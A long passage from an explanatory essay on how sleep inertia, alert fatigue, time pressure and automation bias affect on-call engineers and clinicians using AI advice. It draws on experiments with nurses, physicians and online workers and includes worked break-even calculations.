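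| Restart the database | Yes, unless checkout has stopped entirely | Yes |
| Delete data or widen someone's permissions | Almost always | Yes |
| Confirm the assistant's record of which fix worked | Yes, until morning | No |

The second person has to be awake already. If Dana phones a sleeping colleague, both will have sleep inertia, and the colleague's will be worse because they woke later. If checkout has stopped entirely and nobody else is awake, Dana will have to act at once, and the remaining measures matter most.

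Nobody seems to have tested whether a 30-minute rule reduces errors in real work. The case for it is based on how long sleep inertia lasts in laboratory studies.

### Reducing it

Sleep loss makes sleep inertia worse, so shorter or less frequent on-call periods should help. Being on call can disturb sleep even when no call comes, so Dana can lose sleep during a rota of seven nights in a row even if the week is quiet. Splitting the week with a colleague would give her time to recover. This is sensible, but again nobody has measured its effect on errors after a page.

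Researchers have tested remedies for individuals more thoroughly. Coffee before a planned nap works well, but it doesn't help Dana, who does not know when her phone will ring. Caffeine gum is more practical. In an experiment with active-duty military personnel woken at 1 a.m., those who chewed gum containing 100 milligrams of caffeine reacted faster than a placebo group 12 minutes later, and they took no longer to fall asleep again.

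In the 1999 time-course experiment, participants were impaired on waking whether they got up, showered and ate breakfast in normal room light or stayed in bed in near darkness. Santhi and colleagues found that bluer light made little difference. Special light sources have worked better in laboratories. When researchers tried one in people's homes, it slightly improved alertness and working memory but worsened performance on a visual task, perhaps because the light interfered. For someone about to read charts, that harm would outweigh the benefit. A 30-second sprint on an exercise bike made people feel less sleepy without improving their performance, which could make Dana more confident in a bad decision.

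A gentler routine looks more promising. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) divided 42 people into three groups. For the first five minutes after waking, one group did breathing exercises, stretches and squats, another memorised strings of digits, and the third just pressed a space bar. Over the first 20 minutes, the exercise group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the space-bar group and had 2.3 fewer lapses of attention per test. The digit group improved less consistently.

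This result is useful because Kovac and colleagues' 2020 review had found little evidence that anything done after waking works within 15 minutes. But the groups were small, participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the exercise group had practised the routine every morning for a week. The tests measured reactions and sleepiness but not judgement. An engineer could reasonably try the routine during the half-hour wait, but the result does not justify shortening the wait.

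### Guarding against errors

The third level consists of measures meant to make Dana's mistakes less likely or less harmful while she is groggy. Firefighters lay out their clothes before they go to bed so that they have less to remember. Dana could leave her laptop logged in with the main charts already open. Kovac and colleagues also suggest that team members watch one another for slow or confused replies, which works on a conference call but not when an engineer is alone.

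They emphasised double-checking most, either with another person or with a checklist. A checklist suits the officers' results, in which practised skills held up but improvised judgement failed. Dana's team could write one in the daytime with three questions about any suggested cause. Does the failure differ between servers with the change and servers without it? What else started within the same ten minutes? Has anything the services share reached its limit? The first question alone would have ruled out release 412 without Dana having to think of it at 3:12.

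Kovac and colleagues rate preparation, mutual monitoring and double-checking as measures that organisations could adopt with few or no limitations. The rating reflects ease of adoption, not effectiveness. Aviation already uses checklists successfully to reduce errors in general, but they still need to be tested on people who have just woken up. Controlled trials have measured how gum and exercise affect reaction time, but not how they affect the decisions an engineer makes during an incident.

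A checklist should also say what to do if the plan fails, because four of the woken officers got stuck at that point. It might tell Dana to write down, before she approves a fix, the error rate she expects ten minutes later. If the actual rate is higher, she treats the diagnosis as wrong and calls the person who is awake.

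## Too many alerts and too much work

Dana's page at 3:12 was about a real failure. If the three pages before it had been false alarms, she might have silenced it and gone back to sleep, or dismissed the assistant's note without reading it. Alert fatigue tends to make people ignore good advice, the opposite of automation bias, which makes them follow bad advice. Many researchers expect a heavy workload to make people more likely to accept whatever the machine suggests, but experiments only partly support this.

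### Reminders in New York clinics

The largest measurements of alert fatigue come from medicine, where electronic records log every alert and the clinician's response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York City. These clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

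Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for such low rates. *Overload* means people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss relevant alerts. Uninformative alerts make this worse because someone still has to dismiss them. *Desensitisation* means even a useful alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Sending fewer alerts should fix overload, while changing how alerts look should help with desensitisation.

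The records mostly supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

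The 30% figure implies that the extra reminders achieved almost nothing. Suppose one clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A colleague who gets four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. However, this comparison is between different clinicians, so cutting one clinician's reminders might not have the same effect.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. These counts are a crude measure of workload, since someone who works two days a week may see few patients in a year but still be rushed on both days. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

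To test for desensitisation, the study tracked six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more of those patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

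The effect of repeats may also involve learning. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. They may have learnt that a reminder they had already dismissed seldom contained anything new. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were mistakes, so the clinicians may have been right. Ancker and colleagues treat uninformative alerts as part of overload, but for an on-call team it matters whether the problem is the amount of work or the quality of the alerts, because a quiet week would relieve an engineer who had too much to read without changing her mind about an alert she had good reason to think worthless.

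### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if real faults are rare. Suppose a program checks Dana's payment service once a minute, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly raises an alert on 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and it catches 99. There are also 99,900 healthy checks, which produce 999 false alerts. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or about 9%. The same calculation as a formula is:

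P(fault | alert) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

If this one detector checked once a minute, it would send Dana about 16 alerts a day, of which one or two would be real.

Even a detector that caught every fault would raise the share of real alerts only to 9.1%, whereas reducing false alerts from 1% to 0.1% of healthy checks would raise it to about 50%. The team could also send a page only when two checks in a row fail. If each fault lasts for both checks and the detector's mistakes are independent, about 98 real alerts and ten false ones remain, so 91% are real. In practice, whatever causes a mistake on one check, such as a busy network, will often cause one on the next. Waiting for the second check also delays the page by a minute.

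### Crying wolf

Psychologists call people's reaction to frequent false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues explain that checking false alarms adds work, and that people who feel overwhelmed begin to distrust the system and then ignore it. They cite a drone simulation in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often gave false alarms.

Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. In another experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, people who saw an aid make errors on easy targets trusted it less, even when it was perfect on the difficult ones. If Dana's assistant blames a service that her team switched off last month, she may start ignoring its notes on database faults, even though those may be much better.

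Some people respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to be real, a habit called *probability matching*. An engineer who did this with the detector above would act on about 9% of alerts. If she couldn't tell real alerts from false ones at a glance, she would ignore about 90 of the 99 real faults the detector caught, although the detector missed only one.

The same person can both ignore good advice and follow bad advice. The service members in the Navy sonar experiment accepted about a quarter of the aid's wrong circles and rejected about a fifth of its correct ones. They rejected 22% of the correct circles when they were alert, 17% after midnight and 19% the next morning, and the data were more consistent with no change over the night than with a change.

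Hospital staff have reacted to false alarms in similar ways. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four were mixed. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

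A lack of complaints about alert fatigue is not much reassurance either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said that the current alerts caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. On-call engineers asked about alert fatigue could also say they have none because they don't rely on their alerts.

### Workload and wrong alerts

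If competing tasks draw attention away from checking, as Parasuraman and Manzey proposed, busy people should follow wrong advice more often. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 120 Australian medical students. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and one medicine on each patient's list was unsafe for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients and a correct alert for another three. For the last three, it flagged a safe medicine instead of the unsafe one.

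Each set of three cases had a simple one with three medicines, another simple one in which the system interrupted the student with a dose calculation, and a complex one with eight medicines. Students could look up every medicine in a built-in reference, and the researchers had told them to double-check alerts there.

| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Left out the safe medicine after a false alert |
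|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 79% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 64% |

Correct alerts helped greatly, and students who received them missed the dangerous medicine in 8% of cases. Wrong alerts increased both omission and commission errors. Neither the interruption nor the extra complexity had a detectable effect on either kind of error, and most of the small differences were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

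Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not hard enough, because students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in them as in the simple ones. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, weakens this explanation by reporting that students found the complex cases significantly more demanding. It also cites an earlier finding that students who missed dangerous medicines experienced less mental load than those who caught them. Those who missed them may have felt less load because they were not checking.

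The interruption was also mild. It came only once per case, and when students returned, their half-finished orders were still on the screen, so they could see where they had left off. Dana's interruptions are likely to be worse, because a manager may ask for an update while she is comparing two charts from memory. Keeping her queries and notes visible might help her find her place again.

Complexity did affect how students divided their time. Those who used the reference spent 34% of their time on it in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. Complex cases took about twice as long, so total reading time was probably about a minute in both, but complex cases involved eight medicines instead of three. Students were still about as likely to open the relevant entry, but 46% of those who read the entry contradicting a false alert followed the alert anyway.

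A heavy workload may do more harm when automation stops and a person has to take over. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with a heavier workload than others were less accurate after losing a system that had been doing most of the job. Fatigue had no effect on how well they took over. The study did not reproduce an earlier finding that some people took over faster when they were more tired than usual.

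### Time pressure

Experiments provide stronger evidence that people rely more on an aid when they are in a hurry than that the aid misleads them more often. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again.

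People changed their answer on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. Part of this gap arises because people who see a photo for only two seconds make more mistakes, and so disagree with an accurate system more often. When the system was wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% on two-second pairs and 31% on ten-second pairs. But there were only two such pairs at each speed, and the difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant.

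*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images had a ten-second time limit. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

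People changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice in 19 of 280 cases with the time limit, and in the same number without it. Many of those 280 cases involved correct advice, so wrong advice misled people more than 7% of the time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The errors in the 19 cases averaged 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it, but the researchers did not test that difference for significance.

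Relying on an aid is sensible if the aid is better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid would have alone. When hurried, they followed the aid and performed at least as well as it would have alone. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* also reports that, in a simulated drone search for targets, people depended on an aid more when hurried.

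However, Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022) as a case where time pressure reduced reliance on an automated aid. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid did alone.

These results apply only partly to incidents. The hurried participants judged pictures in seconds, and in the face experiment they couldn't look at the photos again after seeing the system's answer. Dana can open the database charts if she takes the time, so for her the main danger of hurrying is probably that she won't check them. An aid that is right 92% of the time is also much safer to follow in a hurry than an incident assistant that finds the cause of less than half the failures on a benchmark.

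### How many pages one engineer can handle

No study of on-call engineers appears to match the clinic records in size, and few companies publish how many pages their engineers receive or how many are false. The best-known limit is in Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, which allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift because, in Google's experience, an incident takes about six hours of work, including the root cause analysis, the postmortem and any follow-up repairs.

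The limit applies to incidents, and a single incident can produce many pages. A false page needs no postmortem, so it would add little to Google's total, but it still wakes the engineer. If the detector whose alerts are real 9% of the time pages Dana twice a night for a week, she gets up 14 times for about one real fault. Each time, she loses sleep she needs to handle the next page.

AI could make this arithmetic misleading. If an assistant cuts the work per incident from six hours to three, the same calculation allows four incidents per shift. That might be fine during the day, but at night it could mean waking an engineer four times instead of twice. A night limit should therefore count interruptions to sleep as well as hours of work.

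### Letting AI sort the alerts

One fault often sets off many alerts. When the reporting job uses up the database's connections, Dana might get separate alerts for checkout, refunds, order history and the database itself. Software can group these into one incident, and newer tools use AI to decide which alerts belong together and which to suppress. One of the hospital interviewees similarly wanted a single alert when all the blood tests a doctor had ordered were back.

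Grouping alerts reduces the repetition and volume that Ancker and colleagues linked to low acceptance, but the improvement may be modest. They cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after it switched off irrelevant drug alerts. People who have learnt to ignore a system may need to see it be right for some time before they pay attention again.

Suppression also hides some real faults. Suppose an AI filter removes 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones from the 1,098 alerts in the earlier example. Dana then sees about 144 alerts, of which 94 (65%) are real, up from 9% without the filter, and she is much more likely to take each one seriously. But the 954 suppressed alerts include five real faults, and she has no reason to look for them. If she assumes that no alert means no fault, she will make omission errors.

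Grouping can hide a fault even when every alert stays visible. If checkout and refunds both start failing at 3:02 for different reasons, an AI may put them in the same group, and Dana may close the whole group once checkout recovers, while refunds are still failing. Two faults rarely occur at once, but that is no reason to ignore the risk, since most failures that wake people up are also rare.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes software that learns how each clinician responds to alerts and uses this to decide which ones to suppress. So far, single-site studies have shown only that this is feasible. If Dana has been dismissing a useful alert because it arrives alongside forty useless ones, a filter trained on her dismissals could learn to hide the useful one too. Training the filter on whether each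 alert turned out to need action would be safer, though someone would have to record that.

Whether AI sorting reduces the total work depends on how much of it the engineer has to check. If Dana can trust the grouping, she reads one summary instead of 30 alerts, but otherwise she has to read both. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using an AI assistant to understand code increased software developers' workload, regardless of the size of the code or their experience, because they had to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding. Reading code is calmer than handling an outage, so the size of the effect may differ, but an engineer who checks an AI's grouping also has to manage the AI and compare its output with her own understanding of the alerts. Repeated requests to approve the AI's actions would add to that work.

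Routine alerts also teach engineers how a system behaves. Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, argued in June 2026 that engineers learn which services are fragile and what a healthy system looks like by doing the small operational jobs that AI is now taking over. Engineers are left with the incidents the AI could not handle, and they have less practice to draw on. The consultancy offers no data and sells help with incidents, but its argument is plausible for alerts that require some investigation. It is weaker for repeated false alarms, which teach engineers only to ignore them.

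A team can find out what its filter hides by reviewing a random sample of suppressed alerts during the day. In the example, about one suppressed alert in 190 is real, so an engineer who reviewed 50 a week would find a hidden fault about once a month. Weeks of finding nothing could make the reviewer careless too. Adding a few old alerts with known faults to the sample would show whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

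## What wrong AI advice did to nurses and physicians

Clinicians working with AI resemble on-call engineers more than students in a space-capsule simulator do, because clinicians have some training in the field and their own evidence about what is wrong. In the largest of three recent experiments, misleading AI predictions worsened the judgement of nurses and nursing students more than accurate ones improved it. In the smallest experiment, intensive-care physicians rejected most of the dangerous advice they saw. None of the three experiments was designed to test people who were short of sleep or had just woken up.

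### Ten patients and a red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published the nurse experiment in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

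Morey, Rayo and Woods's *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither. People performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

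A loss can exceed 100% because it is measured against how well people told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. Suppose their average rating was 7 for emergencies and 3 for the rest, a gap of four points. A 60% gain widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two kinds of patient. After a 120% loss, people worry slightly more about the patients who are fine than about the emergencies.

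The AI did poorly on some cases that people handled easily by themselves. But when people saw a misleading prediction with one of these cases, they consistently got it wrong, so they did not make up for the AI's weaknesses as they could have.

Explanations did little to prevent this. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, whether the AI was right or wrong. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. The words "probable cause: release 412" at the top of Dana's note could overwhelm the charts underneath in the same way, however good the charts are.

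Morey, Rayo and Woods say their further analyses suggest that people did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. They do not think people were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Effort is hard to infer from concern ratings, so this conclusion is less certain than the ratings themselves. If it is right, the Berlin result is less useful to an engineer at night. The tired students in Berlin avoided errors by opening more readings, but the nurses already had the data in front of them and still misjudged it.

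Incident responders have taken up these findings. Reed quoted the gains and losses to an audience of software engineers, showed them a graph from the study and called for similar tests of people and AI together. He concluded from the graph that AI is more useful for explanations than for recommendations. His conclusion is fair for the cases where the AI was wrong, but annotations alone also helped less when the AI was right. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports that Uptime Labs has since cited the same research at an event for incident responders.

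### The break-even accuracy

If right advice improves performance by an amount *g* and wrong advice worsens it by *l*, the average effect depends on *p*, the share of advice that is right:

average effect = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Advice therefore helps on average only when p is greater than l / (g + l).

The lower figures from the nurse experiment (53 and 96) give 96 / (53 + 96), or 64%. The higher figures (67 and 120) also give 64%. The most favourable combination (67 and 96) gives 59%, and the least favourable (53 and 120) gives 69%. The earlier repair-time thresholds, 60% and 25%, come from the same formula with minutes in place of percentages.

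If we use the midpoint of each range, an assistant that was right 46% of the time, about the best score on OpenRCA in August 2026, would worsen its users' performance by roughly 31% on average. One that was right 78% of the time, the highest score on Cloud-OpsBench, would improve performance by about 23%. These figures are illustrations, because the gains and losses come from the AI's best and worst predictions, and most predictions fall somewhere in between. Engineers may also react differently from nursing students.

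*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research suggesting that people may keep depending on automation that is less than about 75% reliable, even though they would do better to ignore it.

An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose an assistant is right in 95 of 100 incidents and saves 20 minutes in each of those. Four of the five wrong diagnoses waste 30 minutes each. The fifth leads an engineer to delete a database, which takes 24 hours to restore. The team has saved 1,900 minutes and lost 1,560, so its average repair time still falls by about three minutes per incident.

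If each incident carries a 1% chance of the deletion, a team that has used the assistant for 50 incidents has a 60% chance of never having seen it. A team that hasn't seen it would estimate that a wrong diagnosis loses 30 minutes and that the assistant breaks even at 60% accuracy. With the deletion included, a wrong diagnosis loses 312 minutes on average, and the assistant breaks even at 94% accuracy.

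### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI answers, but the training did not fully protect them from wrong AI advice. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, the planned errors were subtle but serious, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

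Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

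The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If these physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so wrong advice probably did more harm to those who read it than the group average shows.

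KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes the comparison group as unassisted, but that group received error-free AI advice. The trial therefore measured the difference between good and bad advice, which is *g* + *l* in the formula. It cannot separate *g* from *l*, so it gives no break-even point and does not show whether these physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests they might have. In it, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

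Everyone in the trial took the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw cues about how accurate the advice was.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician did an examination and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw the AI's doses and could revise the original choice.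 Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones with extreme doses. The physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%). The 92% figure in the study's abstract also includes cases in which the physician let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to its rejection.

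The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these rejections were probably ordinary disagreements, since the physicians' own first doses varied widely for the same patient. Still, blocking sound advice loses its benefit, and the loss grows as the AI improves. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and engineers stopped its suggestions at these rates, they would block about four bad suggestions and 28 good ones out of every 100. In practice, they would probably check such an accurate assistant less carefully and catch fewer of the bad suggestions.

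Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations, the monitor or the patient's chart. They apparently recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, so they had done most of their checking before the advice arrived. If Dana reads the assistant's note before she has looked at anything else, she has no conclusion of her own to compare it with.

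People can stop bad advice and still be influenced by it. After seeing the AI's recommended doses, the physicians changed at least one of their own in 46% of cases. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far the physicians moved from their first dose towards the recommended one. An engineer could likewise refuse a suggestion to restart every database server, restart half of them as a compromise, and still cause an outage.

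Colleagues influenced physicians less than the AI did. In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the AI's advice. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dangerous dose. But junior physicians also requested a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians.

### Obvious errors and experienced people

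| | Nurse experiment | Physician trial | Intensive-care simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 450 students, 12 nurses | 44 AI-trained physicians | 38 intensive-care physicians |
| Wrong advice | Misleading predictions about past patients | Subtle planted errors | Extreme doses |
| When people saw it | Alongside the patient's data | When they chose to consult it | After choosing their own doses |
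| Response to wrong advice | Up to 120% worse than without AI | Right in about 62% of flawed cases (estimate) | Stopped 83% |

The three results are on different scales, but the intensive-care physicians clearly coped best. They had relevant experience, they decided before seeing the AI's advice, and the errors were large. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, and asking them about stopping it encouraged them to look for danger. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Wrong diagnoses in software tend to be subtler, like the one that blamed release 412.

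The evidence about experience is better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Less experienced people may also gain more from AI suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. A new engineer may therefore have both a larger *g* and a larger *l* than a veteran. Morey, Rayo and Woods caution that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistake, though their experiment included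 too few licensed nurses to provide much evidence on this. The mammography result is also an average, so a team cannot assume that its most senior engineer will catch a particular error.

### From patients to failing services

Experience in software is specific to a system. The intensive-care physicians treat sepsis regularly, but an on-call engineer may be responsible for services that other people wrote, in languages she does not use. People are most likely to want AI help when they know too little to check it. Reed describes responders who asked an AI to translate Java code into Go during an incident, because none of them knew Go well and the service's author had left. They had trouble reviewing the result for the same reason. The new code caused a second incident, and Reed estimates that the first one lasted two to three times as long as it would have otherwise.

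Clinicians in these experiments also had several minutes for each case. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes, and those in the simulated ward had no time limit, with about seven minutes planned for each patient. Checking the diagnosis of a software failure can take longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why tired students checked advice in the Berlin simulator but relied on it when guessing distances between cities.

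Engineers can often test a diagnosis by acting on it, which gives them a large advantage over the nurses, who could only rate a patient and move on. Dana, for example, can roll back a release and watch the error rate. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026) explains that incident responders undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

Whether an engineer should act on weak evidence depends mainly on whether the action can be reversed. Suppose a rollback saves 20 minutes if the diagnosis is right and wastes 10 if it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is then 10 / 30, or 33%, which the better assistants already exceed on public benchmarks. If the suggestion is instead to delete a database that would take 24 hours to restore, a correct diagnosis still saves 20 minutes but a wrong one loses 1,440, so the break-even accuracy is almost 99%. A team should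 therefore set an accuracy threshold for each kind of action, because a single threshold would be far too strict for some and far too lax for others.

Even a rollback can do harm that reversing it won't fix. If undoing release 412 leads to more double charges, restoring the release will not refund anyone. Tests can also mislead, as when the restart briefly makes the wrong diagnosis look right. Dana then has to notice that the errors are returning and abandon her explanation, which is what the sleep-deprived participants in *Feedback Blunting* and the newly woken officers found hardest. Being able to test a diagnosis may therefore protect engineers less at night than by day.

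### Testing the engineer and the assistant together

A benchmark score measures how often an assistant is right, but not what people do when it is wrong. Suppose one assistant is right in 80% of incidents, but its mistakes are so plausible that engineers recover from only 5% of them. Another is right in 70%, but its mistakes are easy to spot, and engineers still find the true cause in 80% of the cases it gets wrong. If engineers accept every correct diagnosis, they find the true cause in 81% of incidents with the first assistant and 94% with the second. A company that compared only the assistants' accuracy would buy the first, even though its engineers would do better with the second.

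A strong AI can also add little if people reject its good advice or do not know how to use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

*Joint performance* is how well a person and an AI perform together. Rayo's laboratory has been developing a way to measure it, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. Testers give people increasingly difficult cases with good, mediocre and poor AI output, then plot performance against difficulty. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, this shows the conditions in which performance collapses. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight*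 (2025) reports that Morey, Rayo and Woods want AI for safety-critical work to be evaluated, at a minimum, with the people who will use it and across the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

The researchers have an interest in promoting their own method, but they admit that it is slow, expensive and requires expertise, and that no test before deployment can cover everything that might go wrong. Still, the nurse experiment is a good argument for testing the weak cases separately, because an average over all ten patients would have hidden how badly people did on some of them.

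Dana's team could run a small version with a dozen old incidents that its engineers have not seen. Each engineer would get a correct note from the assistant for some incidents, a vague or wrong note for others, and no note for the rest, and different engineers would get different notes for the same incident. Comparing results with and without notes would let the team estimate *g* and *l* for its own staff and tools. The estimates would be imprecise with only a handful of engineers, but if most of them approved the same wrong rollback, the team would know about it before an outage. A daytime test would not show how the same engineers behave at 3 a.m., so the team would also have to wake some volunteers at night and test them with a note.

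## Ways of presenting advice that make people check it

Changing how an assistant presents a diagnosis can help people catch a wrong one. Most of the methods researchers have tested work by making people think harder, which is hard for Dana at 3:12. A few make checking quicker, and these probably suit her better.

Nearly all the evidence comes from rested people, many of them online workers doing short tasks for a few dollars. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in experiments where experts did tasks from their own field. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept wrong advice more readily than engineers would. But the nurses and physicians described earlier also followed wrong advice, so expertise is only partial protection.

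### Asking for a judgement first

People who see an answer straight away often only judge whether it sounds plausible. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts this habit by making them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

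When people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, they followed 64% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. With the forcing designs, they followed 48%. The share who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion rose from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people with no AI found it on the same meals. The experiment detected no difference between the three forcing designs, so it provides no evidence that answering first is better than waiting.

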